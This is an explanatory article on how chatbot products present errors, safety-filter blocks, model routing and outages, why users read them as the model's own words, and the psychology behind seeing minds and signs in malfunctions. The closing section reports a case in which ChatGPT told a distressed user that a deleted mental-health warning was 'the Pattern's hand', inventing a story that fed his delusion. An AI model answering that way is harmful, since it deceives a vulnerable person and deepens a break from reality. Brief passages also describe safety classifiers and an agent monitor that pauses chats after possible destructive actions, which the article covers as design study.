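# How to present AI errors, filter blocks and outages so that users do not read them as messages from the model

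## Where the words on the screen come from

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in everyday language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google each use a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a huge body of text and generates replies a small piece at a time. Other programs in the product deliver the user's message, check it, pick the model that answers it and display the result, and several of them can also display text that the model did not generate. A service notice is an error, filter block or outage notice that comes from these other programs.

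A service notice can look just like a reply from the model, so a user may take a safety filter's block for the model's own decision. Mistaking the origin of a message in this way is called source misattribution. Telling the origins apart takes some knowledge of the system's parts, which is easiest to gain by following one message through them.

### One message, step by step

Suppose a parent types, "Which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed?" The route that question takes is simplified below. Companies put the parts in different orders, and some checks run while the model is still generating its reply.

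The user's message starts in the app, the program on the phone or in the browser that shows the conversation and sends what the user types. An error can occur before the message leaves the device. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages* attributes the line "There was a problem preparing your chat" to browser extensions and blockers that interfere with the page. Someone at OpenAI wrote that line in advance, and it appears regardless of what the user meant to ask.

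The next source of messages is the network, which includes the user's connection, the public internet and the machines that guard the company's servers. These messages are also fixed text, such as "A network error occurred." Some failures start with neither the user nor the chatbot company. When Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many large websites, had an outage in November 2025, people who opened ChatGPT saw the instruction "Please unblock challenges.cloudflare.com to proceed", according to The Independent's *Cloudflare down*. Account checks also happen around this point. ChatGPT can show "Unusual Activity Detected" because a user's traffic resembles a bot's, and OpenAI's first suggestion is to turn off any VPN (software that reroutes a connection). A notice of limited access is vaguer because, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues*, it can result from either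 a used-up quota or a suspected breach of the terms of service.

If the message gets through, an input classifier, which is a separate program, scores it for signs of danger or misuse. The classifier, or a fixed rule such as a list of forbidden words, can trigger a filter block, which stops or replaces a message or a reply. Google tells developers that its filters can stop a prompt before it reaches the model. In that case the model never receives the parent's question, so it makes no decision about it. The text that comes back is stock wording. An example in Google's *Safety settings* begins "Request blocked due to safety violations (harmful content)", and Google's testing tool for developers shows only "Content blocked".

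Something other than the parent's own sentence may trigger a block. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that the classifiers on its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models run on every request and also read memory, files, search results and material from connected services. An attached PDF could therefore set off a block that looks like a response to the question. OpenAI says in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that an extra check may only delay a reply, and that seeing the notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

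A router then selects which model answers. Large products run several models, some fast and cheap to run, others slower and better at hard problems. OpenAI said the router it launched with GPT-5 in 2025 learned continuously from signals such as when users switched models by hand. Once a user reached the usage limit, a smaller model took over. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might also switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Such a switch is not a failure, and the reply still comes from a model, but a different one from the model the user had been talking to. A sudden change of tone can therefore be the result of routing.

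Anthropic uses classifiers to trigger some switches between models. In toxicology, among other fields, a request with both harmless and harmful uses moves from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5, but everyday health questions should stay with Opus 5.5. After a switch, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that answered.

The language model then generates a reply in tokens, which are small units of text, and normally stops when the answer is complete. If it reaches a length limit first, the reply breaks off, perhaps in mid-sentence, with no explanation unless the app adds one. The model may instead generate a reply that turns down the request, which is called a model refusal. Company policy shapes the training that makes refusals more or less likely, but nobody writes the wording beforehand. In September 2026 OpenAI listed refusals trained into the model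 and classifiers run around it as separate layers of its safety system.

Some replies need tools, which are programs the model can use to search the web, run code, open files or act on the user's behalf. Tools can fail for ordinary reasons. A "File Not Found" error on a link from ChatGPT, for example, may mean only that the file has expired. OpenAI also runs a monitoring system for its Astra models that pauses or ends a chat when it detects that the agent (the model, working through tools) may have misread its instructions, for instance while making destructive changes or moving sensitive data. The model does not write the notice the user sees when this happens. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the interruption does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake. In some cases, such as on mobile, the company cannot give a detailed explanation and the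 user cannot resume the chat.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. *Safety and content filters* describes Google's adjustable filters, which give each reply two scores from 0 to 1 in each of four categories of harm, one for how likely the text is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The developer sets the threshold for blocking. In one of Google's examples, the filter blocks a reply with a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for harassment. The filter then removes the reply's text and gives the model no feedback.

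Streaming complicates this step because chatbots commonly show a reply piece by piece while the model is still generating it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that a block can arrive before any text or partway through, and that they should discard any partial text. Discarding it retracts words the user has already seen. Developers can instead have another model take over. In a streamed reply, the second model continues from the first one's partial text, so a single answer can contain text from two models with a block between them.

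Several parties may write the explanation for such a block. Anthropic supplies a short one, for example "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", which leaves out who or what declined the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which also gives developers access to Claude, has a more informative sample: the request "was blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". In *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic also advises developers to write their own, friendlier messages, so the sentence on the screen may come from an engineer at a company that neither built the model nor wrote the policy. Which employee drafts a given notice is rarely public, though the people responsible for a usage policy have presumably approved wording that cites it.

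The display, the part of the app that draws the text, comes last. It can freeze or go blank. It can also stay on "Thinking…", a progress label the company chose in advance, when the problem is a browser extension or a bad connection.

### Four events, one sentence

Most interruptions to the parent's question are model refusals, filter blocks, technical errors or outages. Refusals and filter blocks both concern the content of the message or the reply. A technical error is a fault in handling a particular request, such as a dropped connection or a broken tool. An outage is a failure of the service itself and affects many users at once. For instance, on November 25, 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is experiencing elevated conversation errors* (2026) reported degraded performance for subscribers on five kinds of paid plan.

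In the invented cases below, the parent sees the same seven words each time: "I can't help with that right now."

| Event | What happened | Who wrote the sentence | What the parent could usefully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model read the question as a request for a recipe and declined | The model, at that moment | Explain that the aim is to store the bottles safely |
| Filter block | A classifier scored the question above its threshold, and the app printed a stock line | A policy team, in advance | Edit the message or try another model |
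| Technical error | The web search tool timed out, and the app printed its catch-all line | An engineer, in advance | Send the same message again |
| Outage | The company's servers were failing for everyone | An engineer, in advance | Wait, and look at the company's status page |

The last column shows why the distinction matters in practice. Resending the same words makes sense after a timeout but is mostly useless after a filter block. Anthropic warns developers that a repeated request to the same model will usually be blocked again. A parent who thinks the model has judged the question improper may not try again.

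Real products have shown messages close to the invented sentence. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reported in 2024 that Gemini responded to such questions with "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", and linked the reply to Google's policy on election topics. Earlier that year, TechCrunch described a similar line from Gemini, "I'm still learning how to answer this question", as a preset message. It also found that questions with typing errors sometimes got real answers, which suggests that a rule was matching the text of the question rather than a model weighing the topic. The message was nonetheless worded as if the model were speaking about itself.

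One cause can also produce several wordings. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) described a fixed filter that stopped ChatGPT whenever certain people's names came up, most famously "David Mayer". Users saw either "I'm unable to produce a response" or "There was an error generating a response". The names caused no trouble when developers accessed OpenAI's models directly, which suggests that the filter was in the surrounding product. OpenAI's current help pages list the second message as a failed response that may be a one-time error, and suggest clicking "Regenerate". That would not have helped if the filter blocked the name every time.

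Even careful observers sometimes cannot tell from the screen what produced a reply. In October 2026 people noticed that AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, named the winner of the 2016 US presidential election but sent anyone who asked about 2020 to the official results. One newspaper writer asked whether Gemini was "trying to win a republican primary", while Google blamed a "technology gap", according to Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, reported on tests of both AI Mode and the separate Gemini app, which did name Joe Biden. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, gathered reports that AI Mode itself answered normally in several other countries, and noted that nobody outside Google can check the company's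 explanation. The differences between countries make a plain model refusal look unlikely, but they do not show whether a fixed rule, a router or a hidden instruction to the model was responsible, or whether a person or the model wrote the reply.

### Why a chat window makes this hard

A notice is non-agentic if it does not present the event as the model's intention, choice or feeling. For example, "A safety filter stopped this reply" is non-agentic, while "I'd rather not talk about that" is agentic, and also false if a classifier caused the stop. The term describes only how the notice presents the event, not whether a model can have intentions. The company is still responsible for a filter block, because its staff decided what the filter should stop.

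The design question is how a product can report an error, a filter block or an outage so that users attribute the message to its real source rather than to the model, and know what to do next.

Error messages are easier to recognize in ordinary software. When a word processor cannot save a file, a grey box with a fixed sentence and a button opens on top of the document. The box looks nothing like the text underneath, and the user has never chatted with the program. In a chat window, the model is the only other speaker, so any text the user did not write seems to come from it. Replies and notices may share the same bubble, typeface and position. The model's replies are also in the first person, so a stock "I can't" reads as one more remark in the conversation.

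The format of the data that developers receive can also lead them to present notices as the model's words. Anthropic returns a classifier's block as a successful response with the role "assistant", which the model's own replies also have, and puts the explanation in a separate field. An app that displays this explanation in the space for the reply makes it look as if the model wrote it.

Voice products can also speak these messages aloud. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that can interrupt the voice model, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. A listener has no border or typeface to set the message apart, so it will seem to come from the model unless it is in a different voice or follows a distinct sound.

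## Why malfunctions lead people to see a mind

A chat window makes a service notice look like part of the conversation, but people also read intentions into failing machines that cannot converse. They plead with a car that will not start and curse at a computer that crashes. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism: attributing human mental states, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Experiments help explain why an error can feel like a message from someone, but most of them used gadgets, robots and simple games, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in a chatbot.

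### Three factors

People anthropomorphize only some things, and only some of the time. A driver may start the car without a thought one morning and stroke its dashboard the next. In *On seeing human* (2007), psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo explained this variation with three factors: knowledge about humans, the wish to explain and predict, and the wish for company.

People know a lot about themselves and other people, so they use that knowledge to reason about something unfamiliar. They are more likely to do so when it has a face, a voice or a name. The business school Chicago Booth describes a driving-simulator experiment in which some participants drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car that introduced itself as Iris in a woman's voice. Those who rode in the Iris car rated it as more intelligent and trustworthy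 than the other participants rated theirs.

Effectance motivation is the wish to explain and predict, part of a general desire to deal competently with one's surroundings. People have little to explain when things go well. Epley again uses the example of a car. If it doesn't start, he says, "then you give it a mind."

The wish for company, or sociality motivation, makes people look for someone to connect with. In one study, people who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire attributed more human traits to objects such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. That result is only a correlation, but in follow-up experiments the researchers made participants feel lonely, partly by showing them films, and these participants saw more sympathy and considerateness in animals.

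An unexplained error mainly strengthens the user's wish to explain and predict, because it interrupts what they were doing and gives no reason. Before anything goes wrong, the chatbot's first-person replies have already led the user to draw on what they know about humans. The wish for company differs from user to user. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely may feel an outage as a loss of contact, although none of these experiments tested that.

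*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) suggests that mental states tie separate events together, which may explain why people see a mind behind a malfunction. The paper recounts a 1944 demonstration in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of shapes moving around a screen. All but one of them described a human drama in which the shapes had motives and feelings. Heider later wrote that, taken purely as movements, the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items".

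A failing chatbot can seem to have a mind because a single motive can appear to explain several unrelated faults. Suppose a reply takes a long time to start, breaks off mid-sentence and is replaced by "I can't help with that right now." The causes might be a busy server, a dropped connection and a generic error message, but the user can't see any of them. The user may instead conclude that the model hesitated, began to answer and then changed its mind.

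### Unpredictable gadgets

In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether unpredictability leads people to see a mind in machines. Waytz's later chapter gives the direction of each study's result, which is enough to show that unpredictability matters, but it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much.

The team first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought of those computers as having minds. People who reported more malfunctions attributed more mind to their computers. This study is the closest in the set to a chatbot error because it concerned real failures of machines that people depended on. It is also the only purely correlational one, so the causation could run the other way. Someone who already thinks of a laptop as stubborn may notice and remember more of its crashes.

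In three experiments, participants evaluated gadgets and robots, some of which behaved predictably and some of which did not. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Being unpredictable is different from being broken, though. A chatbot that has shown the same outage notice all morning is broken but entirely predictable. The experiments apply better to failures that come and go, such as a filter that blocks one phrasing of a question and lets the next one through.

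The researchers also scanned participants' brains. Regions used to think about other people's minds were more active when participants evaluated unpredictable gadgets. Epley told Chicago Booth that perceiving a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor", but the scans are weaker evidence than that remark suggests. The same regions are involved in other kinds of thinking, so their activity is consistent with participants inferring a mind but cannot show that they believed the gadget had one.

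Another experiment varied the participants' motives rather than the machine. Everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting its behavior. That group saw the robot as more humanlike. This is the clearest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it suggests that wanting to predict a machine is enough to make it seem more humanlike, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on robots, similarly links anthropomorphism to anxiety about uncertainty and to how important a prediction seems. On that view, users should be more likely to see a mind behind a failed reply the night before a deadline than behind a failed reply to an idle question.

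In the remaining study, participants watched short films of some moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. Afterwards they felt that they understood and could predict the two they had humanized better than the others. According to Harris (2020), people get the same benefit when something malfunctions, because blaming its mind lets them guess what it will do next and so restores their sense of control. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out that the influence may therefore run in both directions, since uncertainty leads people to see a mind and seeing one makes the world feel less uncertain.

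Waytz cautions that this feeling of mastery may be an illusion, and with a chatbot error it often would be. A user who decides that the model "doesn't want to talk about this" has a satisfying explanation, and so has less reason to find out that the file link had expired. The wrong explanation also leads to wrong predictions. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people feel that its trends were more likely to continue. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who mistakes a timeout for a decision by the model will expect the same decision next time.

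### Losses, unfair offers and marbles

Errors are unwelcome as well as unpredictable, and each quality seems to make people more likely to see a mind behind them. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), the psychologist Carey Morewedge had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Participants judged whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they more often chose human after an unusually bad offer than after an unusually generous one.

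To test whether this happened because people expect humans to be greedy, Morewedge ran a version in which the human partners had no financial stake in the game. The result was the same. In further experiments that used gambles instead of the game, people were most likely to infer that an impartial participant had influenced a gamble when they lost it.

Waytz interprets these results as a product of people's wish to explain events, since bad outcomes seem to need more explanation than good ones. In Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, Morewedge says that people who lose their savings or miss a promotion may suspect that someone was working against them, but rarely credit anyone else when they find their computer files easily. Likewise, few people look for an intention behind a chatbot's quick answer.

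These results show that people look for an agent behind bad news, but not which agent they will choose when several are available. Morewedge's participants had a human partner to suspect, whereas a chatbot user could suspect the model, a hidden moderator or the company. The model is the most visible of these, though after a filter block it would be accurate to suspect the company.

Lack of control has a similar effect. In a 2003 experiment by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, which Waytz summarizes, participants watched marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while the others did so significantly more often. Operating the magnet also let participants see what made the marbles move, so the experiment does not settle whether a chatbot user needs some control, such as a button to press, or just a true account of the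 cause.

Errors and blocks combine all of these conditions. A user cannot see the load on a server or the threshold of a classifier, so the same request may work at noon and fail at one o'clock. The user loses time and sometimes a half-finished answer, and a block can feel like an accusation. During an outage the user can do nothing about the cause. In experiments, each of these conditions made people more inclined to see intentions in a machine, a marble or a gamble, even though they had far less reason to do so than with a chatbot.

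### The robot that cheated

Even so, people do not see every bad and surprising result as intended. In a 2010 experiment at Yale by Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues, participants played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico. With some participants, the robot played fairly. With others, it declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third group, it made the same false claim in three rounds and also changed its hand to the winning gesture.

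According to Hart's course slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, participants took the false announcement for a malfunction. When the robot changed its hand, they took it for cheating, became more engaged and attributed more agency to the robot, meaning that they treated it more like something that acts on purpose. Unfairness alone cannot explain the difference, because participants in both cheating conditions rated the game as less fair and honest than those who had played the fair robot (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014, *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*).

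The two kinds of cheating differed in how well a simple fault could explain them. A robot that announces "I win" while showing a losing hand contradicts itself, as a program with a scoring bug would. A robot that changes its hand to win is harder to explain as a fault, because it appears to register the opponent's move, work out what beats it and act in time, and its announcement then matches its hand. A random fault would not produce the winning gesture every time. Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* that the cheating implied a desire to win.

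A 2015 follow-up by Litoiu and colleagues supports this reading. Their robot changed its hand gesture to win, lose or tie at rock-paper-scissors. Participants were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition, so an odd hand movement alone was not enough to produce the effect. The experiment could not separate the robot's gain from the player's loss, because in this game they always occur together. Litoiu and colleagues proposed that humans have an evolved "cheating detector", but the bias Morewedge described toward blaming agents for bad outcomes would explain the result equally well.

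Yasuda and colleagues tested another possibility, that any breach of social rules makes a robot seem more like an agent. They split 80 people into four equal groups, and each person played 30 rounds. Twice, after losing a round, the robot changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the player or, as a control, said it needed to stretch its hand, depending on the group. Players reacted with visible emotion to the cheating, the swearing and the insults. Players with the cheating robot spoke about 35% of all their words in those two rounds, compared with about 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching.

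After the game, two coders read the players' written descriptions of the robot without knowing which one each player had faced. Only the cheating robot's opponents described it as an agent significantly more often than the control group did. The differences between cheating and swearing or insults were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 20 people in a group. So the experiment gives decent evidence that self-serving action makes a robot seem like an agent, and weaker evidence that rude words do not.

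### From robots to chatbots

A filter block is more like the changed hand than the false announcement. It depends on what the user has just written, arrives at the relevant moment and always goes against the user. If the app also removes an answer that was already partly visible, the effect is very like the robot's switch. A timeout is unrelated to the topic. After two or three timeouts on questions about recipes, most people would probably suspect their internet connection. This suggests that filter blocks should lead users to see a mind more often than technical errors do, even when both show the same message. None of the robot experiments tested that prediction.

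People design filters to block certain content, so users who see a purpose behind a block are wrong only in attributing it to the model. A notice that made the block look like a random fault would replace that false belief with another.

The chatbot's first-person speech could strengthen the effect or limit it. The experiment with Iris suggests that a name and a voice are enough to make a car seem more like a mind, and a chatbot offers much more than that. But if users already see a mind in the chatbot, an error may not add much. Ullman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed 179 people videos of either a human or a robot playing Battleship, once honestly and once moving a ship to dodge a hit. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, the honest robot already scored 4.91, and cheating raised this only to 5.29. The human player's score rose more, from 5.02 to 5.81, though the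 difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The viewers were also only watching, so the cheating did them no harm.

An error could also make a chatbot seem less human, because people don't change the subject with the same eleven words every time or reply with a numeric code. The false announcement in rock-paper-scissors shows that people will accept "it's broken" as an explanation when the failure looks mechanical. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people tend to explain a machine by its intentions when they are uncertain and have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers. An engineer who sees a reply freeze can guess that the server is overloaded, but a user who has never heard of a classifier cannot suspect that one caused the problem.

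A more basic doubt is whether all these ratings measure what people believe, since people say that a printer hates them without believing it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes a long-standing claim that someone can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that the robot really has beliefs. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants*, a study of voice assistants, mentions that yelling at a malfunctioning computer may simply make people feel better. Morewedge's ultimatum game is less open to this objection than the ratings of gadgets and computers, because its participants had to judge whether a real human was on the other side.

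Designers of service notices can therefore learn more from what users do next than from how they talk. Muttering "stupid thing" and clicking "Regenerate" anthropomorphizes the chatbot but does no harm. A user who apologizes to the chatbot and drops a reasonable question about cleaning products, however, has acted on a false belief about where the message came from.

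## Seeing signs in errors: apophenia and the reported cases

Some users decide that an answer froze because they were getting close to a secret, or that a line that briefly appeared was meant for them alone. Psychiatrists described this kind of thinking long before chatbots existed, and their terms help distinguish a common mistake from a sign of illness.

### From coincidence to conviction

Apophenia means seeing meaningful connections among unrelated events. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the idea in his work on how schizophrenia begins. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* (Chun, Brugger and Kwapil, 2019) quotes his definition of it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" together with an experience of "abnormal meaningfulness".

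In Conrad's account, the feeling comes before the belief. The person first goes through a tense phase, which Conrad compared to an actor's nerves before going on stage. They sense that something has changed but can't yet explain it. According to *Making sense of “senseless actions” in relation to criminal insanity*, neutral events and remarks then take on a special significance, which often relates to the person. When an explanation comes, it feels like a revelation. It also brings relief from a sense of impending doom, according to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, and that may be one reason people hold on to it.

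An idea of reference is the belief that a neutral event is a message about or meant for oneself. One proposed explanation is aberrant salience. Salience is the quality that makes something grab attention. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur suggested that the brain gives this quality to the wrong things in psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. The brain's dopamine system seems to play a central part. *Aberrant salience relationship with first rank symptoms* describes a person who experiences many coincidences that all feel meaningful, and a delusion that makes sense of them.

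Chun and colleagues give the example of a newspaper left open at a story about email hacking. Most people would ignore it, or notice the coincidence and forget it. A person with subclinical traits, meaning traits too mild to count as a disorder, might wonder whether it is a sign. A person with active psychosis may be convinced that it is a warning that someone is monitoring their messages.

A chatbot error can produce the same range of reactions. Suppose three users ask about their divorces, and each answer freezes halfway. The first user tries again. The second wonders all evening whether something stopped the answer deliberately, but drops the idea on learning that the service was down. The third is certain that it was a warning and takes the company's outage notice as part of the cover-up. Only the third user's belief resembles a delusion, which the American diagnostic manual defines as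 a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence.

All three users saw the same thing and could describe it correctly. The psychiatrist Kurt Schneider said that in what he regarded as delusions in the narrow sense, the patient's senses are accurate and only the interpretation is delusional. *Understanding delusions* gives the example of a man who sees a real dark cloud and takes it as proof that he will die the next day. A support worker who hears a strange story about a vanishing message should therefore not assume that the user imagined the message.

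Milder forms of pattern-seeing are common. In *Connecting the dots* (2018), people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were also more inclined to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural. The mechanism that links these mild forms to psychosis is harder to find. Chun and colleagues tested 84 students and found that those with more odd beliefs and unusual perceptions reported far more moments of heightened significance than the other students. But they performed no differently from the others on laboratory tasks that measured attention to eye-catching shapes or belief in false causes. The questionnaire results may also be linked partly because their questions were similar.

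### Surprise and purpose

Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023), in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, investigated whether such beliefs arise from the way people learn cause and effect. Teleological thinking is the habit of ascribing purpose to objects and events. The researchers measured it in 600 people over three experiments, using a survey about pairs of unrelated events. In one item, a power outage forces someone to do a big job by hand, and the person then gets a pay raise. Participants were asked to what extent the outage could have happened for the purpose of bringing about the raise.

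The participants also predicted which foods would cause an allergic reaction. If shrimp causes a reaction, and shrimp eaten with rice causes the same reaction, people normally learn little about the rice because the shrimp already explains the result. In one version of the task, participants saw only pairings like these. In the other, the researchers first taught them that two harmful foods together cause a stronger reaction, so they could deduce that the rice was harmless.

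People who saw more purpose in random events (teleological thinking) were more likely to blame the rice, but mainly in the simple version, which had no rule. In the two experiments where 400 people did both versions, mistakes in the simple version predicted teleological thinking (regression coefficient 0.28, p = 0.003), while mistakes in the logical version did not reliably do so (0.13, p = 0.16). A possible reason involves prediction errors, the gaps between what someone expects and what happens, which normally prompt the brain to learn. Based on the team's computer model, these signals seem to be too large in people with strong teleological thinking, so even a redundant or random event feels significant.

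Teleological thinking also correlated with distress from delusion-like ideas, much more strongly in the first experiment (0.52) than in the other two combined (0.20). All of these results are correlations, so they don't establish the causation implied by the word "driven" in the paper's title.

An unexplained error is surprising almost by definition. If the finding carries over from foods to software, a user may feel that the error means something before reasoning about it, and a help page that refutes the idea an hour later comes late. Giving the cause in the error notice itself would make the error less surprising. This is an inference from an allergy game, but designers can act on it with little effort.

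### Does losing control make people see patterns?

Users can do nothing about an outage, and *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) proposed that people who lack control over events try to regain it by finding patterns in them. In one experiment, some participants received random feedback on a puzzle, so nothing they did affected their score. All participants then looked at 12 grainy pictures from which any image had been removed. Those given random feedback reported seeing something in 5.2 of the pictures on average, against 3.5 for those given no feedback, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

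In another experiment, all participants recalled a threatening situation, but half recalled one they had controlled and half one they had not. Those who recalled lacking control saw more images in random dots (2.9 against 0.9 out of ten pictures) and thought conspiracies more likely in ambiguous stories about people's behavior. Since both groups had recalled a threat, fear alone could not explain the difference. Judging by the statistics, each experiment had only about 25 to 50 people, and Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were not large.

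Later attempts to produce the effect mostly failed. In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), Van Elk and Lodder reported seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents. They found no overall effect of threatening people's sense of control, and their Bayesian analysis supported the absence of an effect. They also found strong signs of publication bias, meaning that earlier experiments had been more likely to be published if they succeeded.

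In the first of the six studies in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020), 272 people followed Whitson and Galinsky's instructions almost word for word. Those who recalled a loss of control felt less in control afterwards, but their conspiracy beliefs were, if anything, slightly weaker than the other participants'. This result counts against one possible defense of the original theory, that merely recalling a bad experience is too weak to change how much control people feel. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) pooled the published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect close to zero (d = −0.05, or a twentieth of a standard deviation).

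Stojanov and colleagues did find that people who generally feel less in control of their lives hold somewhat stronger conspiracy beliefs. An outage resembles the brief loss of control in the experiments more than a lasting outlook on life, so it probably does not lead an untroubled user to believe conspiracy theories. The result also weakens the case for giving users a button just to make them feel in control.

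### Expecting someone to be there

According to a popular theory, humans evolved to detect other agents on little evidence, because missing a lion in rustling grass is more dangerous than mistaking the wind for one. Psychologists who study religion have used this "hyperactive agency detection" to explain belief in gods and spirits, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* extends it to language models. On this view, users see a mind behind an ambiguous error because human brains over-detect minds when the evidence is unclear.

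*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested a rival account. The researchers showed 74 people short animations of white dots that either traced a walking human figure or were scrambled, and hid both kinds among varying numbers of other moving dots. Half the displays contained a walker, but the researchers told one group to expect a walker in 75% of them and the other group to expect one in only 25%.

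People who expected walkers said "yes" more often, and the gap between the groups was largest when the display was noisiest. Noise by itself made participants more inclined to answer "no", the opposite of what an oversensitive agent detector would produce. Belief in the supernatural did not predict false sightings on its own. The results fit a theory in which people see an agent that is not there when they expect one and the evidence is too poor to correct them.

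Both conditions are usually present in a chat window, where users expect the next line to come from the model and "Something went wrong" is about as informative as a screen of moving dots. A designer can weaken the expectation by making the notice look unlike a reply, or improve the evidence by stating the cause. The 26 participants who guessed the experiment's purpose early on showed no clear effect of expectation, which is a weak hint that awareness also helps. However, Szymanek and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and people who see through an experiment may differ from others in many ways.

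### The arithmetic of coincidence

A user can notice patterns accurately and still see signs in errors. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often reported controlling events they had not influenced, but mostly when the events had lined up with their actions by chance. They were responding to a real but meaningless correlation. A chatbot user who sends enough messages will run into such correlations too.

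Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heavy user sends 200 messages a day and 0.5% of them fail for technical reasons. The user then sees an average of 200 × 0.005 = 1 failure a day. Suppose also that 10% of the messages are emotionally charged, perhaps about a death or a breakup, and that the failures are unrelated to content. Each failure then has a 90% chance of following an ordinary message. The chance that five failures all do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them follows a charged message.

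A user sees five failures in about five days. After a month and 30 failures, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 96%. For someone in a crisis, half of whose messages are charged, it is 97% after five failures. Among a million users like the first one, about 410,000 would see such a coincidence within the week, and only a few of them need to post a screenshot for the story to spread.

The user is unlikely to do this calculation, because the evidence against the pattern is unremarkable. They sent about 100 emotionally charged messages in those five days. Even if every failure had affected one of them, 95 would still have received a normal reply, but people rarely remember when a chatbot answers a question about their father without trouble.

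Real failures also come in bunches. A server problem may break five replies within ten minutes during one painful conversation, and that will look much more deliberate than one failure a day. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it shows how ordinary these coincidences are but doesn't predict what any particular user will see.

### When the user's words did cause it

The reasoning above works for timeouts and outages but not for filter blocks, because a classifier reacts to what the user wrote. Suppose a classifier blocks one in 20 charged messages and one in 1,000 ordinary ones. If the same user sends 20 charged messages and 180 ordinary ones a day, they would see about one block a day after a charged message and 0.18 after an ordinary one. Charged messages would make up 10% of the user's messages but precede about 85% of the blocks.

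Now suppose the app shows the same vague notice for blocks and technical failures. The user sees a little over two failures a day, and about half of them follow a charged message, five times the share expected by chance. A user who concludes that certain subjects trigger the errors is right, even if they are wrong to think that the model took offense or that a person was reading along.

If the company told such a user that errors are random, the user could find out otherwise by watching what happens next, and would then have reason to distrust the company's next explanation. No one can call a user's suspicion apophenia without knowing whether the event was a fault or a block, and outsiders have had to guess in most of the reported cases.

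### The message that "magically deleted"

The clearest case of a user reading an apparent service notice as a sign is Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan. According to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), he had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it, in May 2025, about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. He had just been through a difficult breakup. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. Within days he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and by his own account he was talking to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day.

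About five days in, Torres told ChatGPT that he had received a message telling him to get mental help, "and then it magically deleted". ChatGPT replied: "That was the Pattern's hand — panicked, clumsy and desperate." The model had no record of what had happened on his screen, and it made up an explanation that fitted the story that had developed in their conversation.

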